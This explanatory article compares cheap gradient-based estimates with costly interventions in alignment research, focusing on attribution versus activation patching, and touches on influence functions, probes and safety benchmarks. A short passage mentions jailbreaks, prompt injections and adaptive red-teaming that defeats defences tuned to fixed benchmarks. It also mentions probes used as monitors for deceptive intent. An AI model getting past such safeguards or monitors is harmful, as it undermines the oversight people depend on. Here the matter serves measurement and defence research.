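# When cheap estimates and costly interventions disagree in alignment research

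## Two ways to learn what a model does, and why they can disagree

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it is measurement. A researcher may want to know which parts of a language model produce an answer, which training examples led the model to give it, whether the model relies on a piece of information that its internal state contains, or whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. Researchers can come close to settling each question with an experiment, by changing the part, retraining without the examples, erasing the information, or mounting the attack. They can also estimate each answer with less work, by computing a score from the existing model instead of running the experiment.

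The experiment often takes too much computation or labor to run. Testing every part of a model takes one run of the model per part, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing every training example takes one training run per example. Finding out whether a safeguard holds takes sustained work by skilled people. So researchers use a *cheap estimate* instead, a score they can get without carrying out the change, removal or attack whose effect they want to know. In a *costly intervention*, they carry it out and measure what follows. The two can disagree, and what to believe then depends on why they do.

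### What researchers measure

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits through layers of arithmetic, using billions of parameters whose values come from training. The intermediate results are called *activations*, and they differ from one input to the next. A *component* is a part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as a neuron or an attention head. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

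Training uses *gradients* to adjust the model's parameters and lower the *training loss*, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually follows. A gradient gives, for each number in the network, the rate at which some output would change if one nudged that number alone. Gradient methods take little compute because a single backward pass through the network computes all these rates at once.

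Measuring a component's effect requires a single number that represents the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues use the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Jessica". A common score is the *logit difference*, here the logit for "Jessica" minus the logit for "Michael". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it over probability, because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of any component that raises both logits equally. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that the score depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and that this choice may mean little when several continuations are plausible.

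*Activation patching* directly measures how an attention head affects this score. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, in which Ashley gives the drink, and stores the head's activation. The researcher then reruns the first prompt with the stored activation in place of the head's own. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1 (invented figures), the head's effect is −2. *Attribution patching* estimates this effect without the extra run by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score.

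An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Removing one of N examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/N, so an influence function can also estimate the effect of removing it. This approximates the result of *leave-one-out retraining*, in which the researcher trains again without the example and compares the two models.

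A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether its behaviour depends on what the probe detects. *Ablation* removes or overwrites a component or a direction (a fixed pattern across many activations). *Steering* adds a direction to push behaviour one way.

Safety testing has a similar pair of methods. A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts. It usually yields an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. In *adaptive red-teaming*, people or programs change their attempts in response to what the system does.

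### Observing and intervening

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about the inside of models using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, or whether A goes together with B. The middle rung covers interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above.

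Their running example is refusal. Suppose the activations h at some layer predict which prompts a model refuses. In symbols, p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y indicates whether the model refused. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. The interventional question concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the refusal rate when a researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. The association doesn't determine this rate, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that shapes h and also causes refusal by a separate route. In that case, h would predict refusal very well, but overwriting it would leave the refusal rate unchanged.

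The word "observational" fits the four estimation methods unequally. It fits probes best, since a probe only reads activations from undisturbed runs and is open to the confusion just described. It fits static benchmarks less well, because the tester chooses the prompts, which is already an intervention on the input. Red-teamers also choose prompts and need not alter anything inside the model, but unlike in a static benchmark, each prompt depends on the last reply.

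Attribution patching and influence functions estimate causal effects without replacing an activation or removing a training example, so they take little compute. Attribution patching uses a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change under a small intervention. The gradient is computed from the network's own equations instead of from correlations across a sample of prompts, so a hidden common cause can't bias it as it can bias a probe's results. The estimate can still be wrong because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a full replacement. Influence functions apply the same idea to training, with further assumptions about how training ended.

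### Approximations and proxies

A better division starts from the *estimand*, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An *approximation* is an easy-to-compute estimate of the same estimand that the intervention measures, so the two differ only by numerical error. A *proxy* is an easy-to-obtain measurement of a different quantity, which researchers use because they expect it to vary with the one they care about.

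Imagining the cheap method working perfectly helps to tell whether a disagreement comes from its errors or from the two methods measuring different things. Without numerical error, attribution patching would return the same result as activation patching. A probe that never erred would still not show whether the model uses the property it detects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A benchmark with a million prompts and flawless scoring would give a very precise failure rate for those prompts, but an attacker could use others.

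Whether a method counts as an approximation, a proxy or a direct measurement depends on the question it is used to answer. Influence functions approximate the effect of retraining when the training objective is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training has reached that point. Large networks meet neither condition. For them, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the calculation approximates the result of changing an example's weight while penalising any departure from the model's present parameters and predictions. The same score is therefore an approximation of that result and a proxy for the effect of retraining from scratch. A probe can change from a proxy to a direct measurement if the purpose is a monitor that raises an alarm when activations carry signs of deceptive intent, because the monitor needs those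 signs to be decodable and the probe measures decodability directly.

With that caution, the four pairs compare as follows.

| Question | Cheap method and what it measures | Rough cost | Costly method and what it measures | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which components produce this output? | Attribution patching: a gradient estimate of each component's patching effect (approximation) | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, for all components together | Activation patching: the change in score after replacing one component's activation | One forward pass per component, for each pair of prompts |
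| Which training examples shaped this behaviour? | Influence function: the estimated effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight (approximation in the classical case) | Gradients for the training examples, plus an approximate solution to a very large system of equations | Leave-one-out retraining: the difference between models trained with and without the example | One training run per example, more if the researcher averages over repeated runs |
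| Does the model use this information? | Probe: how well a small classifier can read the property from activations (proxy) | One forward pass per labelled example, plus training the classifier | Ablation or steering: the change in behaviour after altering the representation | Fresh runs for every alteration, plus judging the outputs |
| Will the safeguards hold against an attacker? | Static benchmark: the attack success rate on fixed prompts (proxy) | One response per prompt, plus scoring | Adaptive red-teaming: whether attackers who learn from the replies can succeed | Many rounds of attempts by skilled people or attack programs |

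### Three sources of disagreement

**Numerical error** arises when an estimate measures the right quantity but gets its value wrong. Gradient methods approximate a curved response with a straight line. Take the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. At x = 6 its value is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. Moving x to −2 lowers the value by 0.88, to 0.12, but multiplying the slope by the distance predicts a drop of only 0.02. An estimate can therefore be near zero for a change that has a large effect. Influence functions have an additional source of error because they require solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as the model has parameters, which researchers can only do approximately in practice.

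**Different estimands**, or quantities being estimated, produce disagreement even when both measurements are flawless. Probes and benchmarks are the obvious cases, but a single phrase such as "the effect of this training example" can also refer to more than one quantity. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, illustrates this with a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and updates its policy after each reward. To measure how much the first observation mattered, one can weaken the first update and then either feed the learner the second round exactly as it happened or let it choose again, in which case it may pick another option and collect different data. These two procedures are equivalent on a fixed dataset but not for the bandit, and the same issue arises wherever a language model's later training data depend on what the model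 has already learned. Rege concludes that one has to specify what an approximation is meant to approximate before asking how accurate it is. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call a difference between two questions a "gap" and reserve "error" for failures of calculation.

**A faulty or noisy intervention** can make the two methods disagree even when the estimate is right. Patching can force a network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and a red team can run out of time. Although a successful attack proves that the attack is possible, a failed red-team campaign shows only that this team did not find one.

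Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. If the estimate is numerically inaccurate, researchers can improve it or run exact tests of the cases that matter. If the two methods estimate different quantities, greater precision won't help, and researchers have to return to the question they meant to answer. If the experiment was bad, they need to repeat or redesign it. The difference between the two numbers isn't enough to identify the cause, so it is worth running small checks before choosing a remedy. For patching, researchers can move an activation only a tenth or a hundredth of the way to its replacement value. If the relative mismatch shrinks along with the step, it came from the straight-line assumption. For retraining, they can repeat the run with nothing removed. If the repeats differ among themselves as much as the two methods do, there may be no disagreement to explain.

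### False positives, false negatives and rank correlation

Researchers mostly use quick estimates to pick candidates from a long list, where two kinds of mistake matter. A *false positive* is a case that scores high but shows no effect under intervention, such as a high-scoring component whose replacement changes nothing. A *false negative* is a case that scores low but has a real effect.

False negatives are worse than false positives. Kramár and colleagues describe a routine in which the researcher patches components one by one, in descending order of estimated effect. Each false positive wastes one run but is discovered in the process, whereas false negatives stay hidden unless the researcher patches every component, which the estimate was meant to make unnecessary.

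In safety testing, a false negative is a system that passes the benchmark but then fails against an attacker. Benchmarks err in this direction partly as a matter of logic, because an attacker who tries the benchmark's prompts and then others can only add to the number of successful attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studies defences against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads). It adds a practical concern, which is that existing fixed datasets are so limited that a defence may work against them and little else.

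To judge an estimation method as a whole, we need *paired measurements*, which are cases measured by both estimate and intervention. The usual summary is a correlation, and Barez and colleagues allow either Pearson's or Spearman's. Pearson's compares the values themselves, while Spearman's is a *rank correlation*, which compares only their order. Spearman's is 1 when both methods put the cases in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. For n cases without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a case's two ranks.

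Rank correlation suits a method used to draw up a shortlist, but it ignores the size of the effects. An estimate that was always half the true effect would score a perfect 1, so Barez and colleagues also list the average absolute difference between estimate and effect. A single large mistake may also barely lower the rank correlation. Suppose a method ranks the most important of 100 components last but puts the other 99 in the correct order. The rank correlation is still 0.94. A researcher who trusted that figure and patched only the top ten would never test the most important component.

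## Gradient estimates of a component's effect, and how far they miss

Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching measures, so researchers can measure its error by running both on the same components. Here, the activation patching result counts as the true effect, though whether activation patching is itself a sound experiment is a separate question.

### What activation patching measures

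The experiment needs two prompts and a score. Kramár and colleagues call the first the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and the second the noise prompt, which supplies replacement activations. In one of their pairs, the clean prompt mentions Barcelona and the model has to supply the country, while the noise prompt mentions Beijing. Their score is the negative log probability of the right answer, "Spain", so it rises when a replacement activation makes that answer less likely. To test one component, the researcher stores its activation from the noise prompt and reruns the clean prompt with that activation in place of the component's own, so that every later layer recomputes from the altered value.

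Write a for the component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ for its activation on the noise prompt, and M for the score as a function of that one activation. The effect of the patch is then

Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

Because the later layers recompute, Δ includes every route by which the component can influence the answer, however many other components lie in between.

Patching each component takes a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues treat a neuron as a separate component at every token position, so they count 2.7 billion components for a single prompt in Chinchilla 70B. If we could do a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take a month. That would cover one pair of prompts, and most questions require an average over many pairs.

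### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Attribution patching starts from the same function M. Let δ = a′ − a be the change that the patch makes to the activation. Taylor's formula writes the score after the patch as a series around the starting point:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + terms in δ², δ³ and so on.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of the score at the starting point. Subtracting M(a) from both sides and dropping everything after the linear term leaves the estimate:

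Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ.

The dot means multiplying each number's change by its rate and adding the results. Suppose an activation of two numbers goes from (1, 2) to (3, 1), so δ = (2, −1), and the gradient at the start is (0.5, 0.2). Then the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Two forward passes and one backward pass from the clean prompt's score give these numbers for every component, so 2.7 billion multiplications replace the 2.7 billion extra runs.

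The true effect is exactly δ times the *average* gradient along the straight path from a to a′. Attribution patching uses the gradient at a instead, so it errs when the slope there differs from the average slope along the path.

### One curve, two opposite errors

This error can get large in attention. At each token, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vector of every token it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that key's token follows the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the token's score relative to the others.

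The table compares the true change in the weight with the change that the starting slope predicts. The slope is 0.0025 at x = 6 and 0.25 at x = 0.

| Move in x | True change in weight | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| 6 to 3 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 0 to 1 | +0.231 | +0.250 |
| 0 to 3 | +0.453 | +0.750 |
| 0 to 6 | +0.498 | +1.500 |

A move from 6 to 0 cuts the weight from almost 1 to 0.5, and the gradient estimate of that change is about 34 times too small. The reverse move changes the weight by the same amount, but the estimate is three times the true value and would take the weight from 0.5 to 2, which is impossible. In both directions, the estimate is more accurate for shorter moves.

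The starting point is partly the researcher's choice. Kramár and colleagues run the clean prompt and patch in activations from the noise prompt. Other researchers do the reverse to see whether an activation from the clean prompt restores the answer. The estimate for the same head and prompts can therefore be too low with one choice and too high with the other.

The estimate changes if the slope is taken elsewhere along the path. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) averages the slopes at the two ends, which would predict a change of 0.76 here. The slope halfway along would predict 0.27. Neither is close to the actual change of 0.50, but both are closer than the estimates from either end alone, 0.015 and 1.5. Most patches in language models are gentler than this one. For those models, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients come close to the effect of patching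 a model's whole internal state at one point, while gradients at the starting point err more.

### How important components end up near zero

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large true effect and a small estimate, and traced them to two causes.

The first is *saturation*, the move from 6 to 0 in the table. On the clean prompt, the component feeds a flat stretch of some curve, where small changes do nothing, but the patch moves it off that stretch. When they ranked the components of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on the Barcelona prompt, many keys and queries ranked far lower by estimate than by true effect. In many of these cases the patch had also changed an attention weight by a large amount, as saturation would predict. Stronger evidence is that most of these misses disappeared when they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the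 gradient only for the rest of the network.

The second cause is *cancellation*. A component can affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the final output, and indirectly, through what it changes in later layers. For example, if the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 10%, it gives −9.9 for the indirect effect and +0.1 for the total, a tenth of the true value. If it understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +1.9, so cancellation can inflate an estimate as well as hide a component.

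There is less evidence for cancellation. Kramár and colleagues recalculated the estimates while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts cancellation between opposing contributions, and three badly underestimated neurons rose sharply in the ranking. If cancellation caused the underestimates, these neurons' direct effects should have been much larger than their total effects. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain its low estimate only if its indirect effects cancelled one another. Cancellation also tends to depend on the pair of prompts, and it matters less in averages over many pairs.

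A poor choice of score can make attribution patching miss the effect of every component. Researchers sometimes score a patch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so attribution patching returns zero for every component.

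In tests by Kramár and colleagues on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching still found the most important components with less total compute than every alternative they tried except their own improved version of it. But they assessed only how it ranked components. They did not compare the sizes of estimated and true effects or count the components whose estimates were too high, so their results give little evidence about inflated estimates.

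### Where the error comes from

Saturation and cancellation are patterns that show up in particular cases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general expression for the error by keeping the next term of Taylor's formula:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The product δᵀHδ measures the curvature in the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the remainder, and its size is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch and L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along it.

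When the remainder is small, the gradient estimate is too small in size if the curvature term has the same sign as the estimate, and too large if it has the opposite sign. If the curvature term has the opposite sign and is also larger in size than the estimate, the estimate has the wrong sign. Estimates for short patches are more accurate in relative terms, because halving δ halves the estimate but quarters the curvature term, which halves the relative error.

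For the S-shaped curve, however, the curvature term does poorly over long moves. Adding it to the estimate for the move from 6 to 0 changes −0.015 to −0.059, still far from −0.498. For the move from 0 to 6, the term is zero because the curve switches from bending upward to bending downward at x = 0, so the remainder accounts for the whole error of 1.0. In actual models the term usually captures more of the error. Zhang and Wang found that including it cut the error for attention heads by 72–90%. But in one setting, which paired Pythia-410M with the drink-giving task described earlier, patches were so large that including the term more than doubled the error for the most important heads.

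Zhang and Wang also conclude that most of the error comes from curvature in the downstream network, meaning everything after the patched component. The neuron under test adds up its inputs to give a number z, then passes z through a curved function f. The curvature of the full network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), the curvature of f alone, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

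For attention heads this conclusion is hard to dispute, because the patch changed the head's output, after its softmax, so all remaining curvature is in later parts of the network. For neurons the evidence is less clear. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the score with respect to z is M″·f′(z)² + M′·f″(z), where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature, f″(z), is multiplied by M′, which varies greatly between neurons, so f″(z) could be useless as a predictor even if M′·f″(z) made up most of the total.

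Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the neuron's function, f, affects the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons before f and 4% when they patched them after it, with the same later layers in both cases. Kramár and colleagues chose to patch after f for this reason.

Layer normalisation was another suspected source of attribution patching's error. It divides the activations at each layer by their standard deviation, so every component's effect depends on the size of all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained versions of the language model GPT-2 to work without it. This reduced the average error of a different shortcut, which estimates each attention head's direct contribution to the output, from 49% to zero. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate,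 so attention and the neurons' activation functions are likelier sources of its error.

### Early and recent measurements

Syed and colleagues made the first comparison to draw attention. They studied *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output into another, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates agreed weakly with the true effects, and a straight line fitted to them explained 27% of the variation in true effects (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, so they inferred that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

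That inference is shaky because scatter alone can produce a slope this shallow, even if neither quantity is generally double the other. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the true effects had nearly the same spread.

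Their better evidence comes from individual edges. They moved an edge's activation from its clean value to its replacement in small steps and plotted the score. The score rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the final score. The same happened with the other outlying edges they examined. Because they chose outliers, these results show how overestimates arise but not how common they are.

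Even with these errors, on two of three tasks attribution patching was better than a slower search based on activation patching at recovering the sets of edges that human researchers had identified. Separating important edges from unimportant ones evidently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects.

Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for fourteen model-task pairs, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects across heads.

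| Task | Pairings | Error on the top five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives the drink | 5 | 15–22% |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 4 | 7–44% |
| Completing a factual statement | 5 | 42–69% |

The lowest error, 7%, comes from Gemma-2-2B on the year task and may be unreliable, because that model splits the two-digit numbers central to the task into separate tokens. The next lowest is 15%. Larger models did not consistently have smaller errors. On factual statements, the error was 61% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 52% for the 2-billion-parameter version. The tasks also differed in their replacement prompts, which swapped names in the drink task and inserted a random token in the other two, so the differences in error between tasks can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

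These errors are much larger than those for a typical head. Across all heads and prompts, the median error was between 4% and 7% in four models. The two measures have different denominators, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a low median doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for the heads that matter most. Errors also grew with the size of the unit patched. When Zhang and Wang patched the residual stream, the running total that all components read from and add to, the median error was 42–45%.

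Gradient estimates can rank heads well and still be far off on the size of their effects. To compare rankings, Zhang and Wang used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, or agreement on about 68% to 86% of pairs. The highest value was for Gemma-2-2B on factual statements, where the error on the top five heads was still 52%.

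An estimated ranking can also be nearly right but omit an important component. In GPT-2 on the drink task, the head L4H11 (number 11 in layer 4) had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Its estimated effect was 0.174, less than a quarter of the true effect, which ranked it 27th. The estimated top twenty included all of the true top twenty except L4H11.

### Two robot models, two verdicts

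Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied both methods to models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. They compared Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They altered the instructions, for instance by substituting synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. Then they ran the model on the altered instruction, restored one layer's activation from the original instruction, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

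In GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates closely tracked the patching results, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. The estimates were too small for most layers of π0.5, and some had the wrong sign. In four layers, the gradient estimates predicted almost no change or a slight rise in the movement error, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but restoring the activation lowered the error by 0.05 to 0.35.

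Reversed directions don't explain the whole failure. Without them, the rank correlation for π0.5 rose to 0.251, still not statistically significant, and the Pearson correlation hardly changed. The size of the patched unit doesn't explain the contrast between the models either, since Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole-layer attention outputs in both. The contrast might come from how each model feeds language into movement generation, but the models differ in other ways too, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat any link between architecture and their findings as a hypothesis. They also used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to patch. Layers with wrongly low estimates were therefore less likely to be tested, so even the near-perfect agreement in GR00T N1.7 may somewhat overstate the estimates' accuracy.

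### Which way the errors run

Attribution patching can overestimate or underestimate effects, and each study's design influenced which errors it could find. Kramár and colleagues searched for components the method misses and found saturation and cancellation. Syed and colleagues examined outlying edges and found concave curves that inflate estimates. The more systematic 2026 comparisons mostly found underestimates where effects are large. Zhang and Wang report that the gradient tends to understate the effects of heads whose activations change most under the patch, including L4H11, and the estimates for most layers of π0.5 were too low. Such underestimates are false negatives, which can't be found by checking only the top-ranked components.

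The errors are also less random than the scatter in these comparisons might suggest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in one GPT-2 example. On a single prompt, many components' errors tended to have the same sign. A shared positive error makes helpful components look weaker than they are and harmful ones look stronger, so it can distort a ranking by effect size. Each component's error also tended to recur from one prompt to the next, so averaging over more prompts leaves much of the error in place.

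## Spending a limited number of exact patching runs

Suppose a researcher has a gradient estimate for every component and enough compute to patch a few hundred. Few strategies are better at finding the most important components than patching those with the highest estimates, but this leaves errors in the other estimates uncorrected.

Before rationing runs, it helps to calculate how many it would take to patch everything. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, patches each of the 1,152 attention heads separately. Connections between components are far more numerous than heads. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), exact measurement takes two forward passes per connection per prompt. Zhang and Wang count 32,491 connections in GPT-2, so measuring them all on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes.

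Another way to save runs is to patch groups of components before individual ones. *HydraHead* (2026) patches all the heads in a layer together, then patches heads one at a time in the layers that pass this screen. The screen can discard a layer in which one head raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount.

### Patching the highest scores

Kramár and colleagues call patching down the ranked list *verification*, but it exposes only false positives, not the false negatives below the cut-off. *FlyHack* (2026) counted false negatives in a model of the fly's visual system small enough to measure every connection exactly. Attribution patching left 72 connections from the true top 20 outside its own top 40. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over several points along the patch, left out 127. If these counts run over all 20 pairings of model and behaviour in the comparison,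 a researcher who patched twice as many connections as they hoped to find would still have missed 18% of the 400 important connections with attribution patching and 32% with integrated gradients.

The ranking can also be close to useless. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports attribution patching results for five training runs of a small model. The correlation between estimated and true effects was negative in three runs and never higher than 0.585. The paper's explanation is that a model at the end of training is near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient on any batch is small and mostly noise. Verification ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so a negative correlation doesn't necessarily put the least important ones first, but a ranking based on noise is no better than a random one.

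Integrated gradients with 32 points per component brought the correlation above 0.9995. But that takes 32 forward and backward passes for each component, while patching the component gives the exact answer in a single forward pass. A more accurate estimate is more useful if it still covers all components at once. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a different rule for passing importance backwards through the network. Its scores matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, mainly for the residual stream and the outputs of whole neuron layers.

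Verification measures each component alone, but a group may behave differently. It also favours components that happened to do well on the prompts used to choose them. To address both problems, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches the top heads together in groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on, using a second set of prompt pairs, and then tests the chosen group once on a third set. Random groups of the same size serve as a control.

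### Repairing the estimates before ranking them

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, has one repair for saturation and another for cancellation, the two causes of false negatives they identified.

The saturation repair applies to an attention head's queries and keys. Patching one of these changes the attention weights first and affects the rest of the network only through them. AtP* computes the new weights exactly and uses the gradient for everything after that:

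Δ̂ = Σₖ (wₖ′ − wₖ) · ∂M/∂wₖ.

Here wₖ and wₖ′ are the weights on token k before and after the patch. The earlier example patch moves a token from 6 to 0 on the S-shaped curve. If M rises by 2 per unit of attention to that token and does not depend on attention to the other tokens, the ordinary estimate is 2 × (−0.015) = −0.03, and the repaired one is 2 × (−0.498), or about −1.

Applying the repair to all keys and queries takes less compute in total than two forward passes. Changing one key leaves the attention weights on the other tokens in the same proportions to one another, so the patched token's new weight determines all the others. Using this relationship is much faster than recomputing every weight separately for every patched key.

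*GradDrop*, the repair for cancellation, computes the estimates once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1 rather than L, because blocking the component's own layer also removes its direct effect.

The earlier component has a direct effect of +10, an indirect effect of −9 and a gradient estimate of −9.9 for the indirect part, so its ordinary estimate is 0.1, although the true total is 1. If the model has 12 layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. These add up to 11, so GradDrop returns 1. The exact match with the true total is a coincidence, but the component's score is now ten times higher, so it may make the shortlist.

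GradDrop takes up to L extra backward passes, or about half that if the calculation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, where cancellation matters less, they recommend only the saturation repair for attention and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. Zhang and colleagues used AtP* to choose which neurons to verify in Gemma-2-9B. The runs took longer than with ordinary estimates, and the remaining error was almost the same, at 1.29% on the drink-giving task in both cases.

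### Patching random groups to bound the misses

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound how large an effect a missed component could have. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their tests). Then they form a random group by including each remaining component with a small probability, such as 1%, patch the whole group at once and record the effect. They repeat this with many groups.

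The estimated effect of a component is d = ī₊ − ī₋, where ī₊ is the average effect of the groups that contain it and ī₋ is the average effect of the groups that don't. Each run gives information about every component. If each component has probability p = 1% of being in a group, 10,000 runs put it in about 100 groups, regardless of how many components the model has.

To get a bound, choose a size θ and test, for each component, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ. The test statistic is

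t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the effects in the two sets of groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of groups. A large t makes an effect of θ or more implausible. The bound is the smallest θ that the test rejects for every component at the chosen confidence level, say 99%. Testing thousands of components doesn't weaken this. If some component really has an effect of θ or more, the conclusion can be wrong only if that component's own test errs, which happens at most 1% of the time.

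On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, the bound fell to the size of the largest real miss fairly early. On a set of prompts with no large miss, it kept falling with more runs, and it took much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

The method assumes that the effects of the components in a group roughly add up. If a component interacts with others, d is off by p times the sum of those interactions. A smaller p reduces this bias, but it also puts each component in fewer groups, so the bound takes more runs. Even a perfect bound covers only the effect of patching a component alone, and two heads that can each take over from the other may both have effects near zero.

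### Flagging suspicious estimates and correcting them

Zhang and Wang use curvature to pick out estimates that are likely to be wrong. The leading term of the error is ½δᵀHδ, so they define a *reliability score* as the size of that term relative to the estimate:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A high value means the estimate is unreliable, despite the measure's name. At 0.1, the error is probably about a tenth of the estimate, and at 1 it may be as large as the estimate.

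The curvature term can be computed without writing out the matrix H, which can be enormous. The dot product of the gradient g with δ is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the activation gives Hδ, called a *Hessian-vector product*. The dot product of Hδ with δ is the curvature term. This takes one forward and two backward passes. Adding half the curvature term to Δ̂ gives the corrected estimate.

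For L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, the correction raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404. The true effect is 0.765, so the correction closes just under 40% of the gap and moves the head up to 12th. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates (its recall). Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad. Flagged estimates were therefore roughly twice as likely to be bad as estimates overall, and only about 3% of unflagged estimates were bad.

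The score can also be zero when the estimate is badly wrong, as with the S-shaped curve's move from 0 to 6. The reverse move has an R̃ of about 3 and would be flagged.

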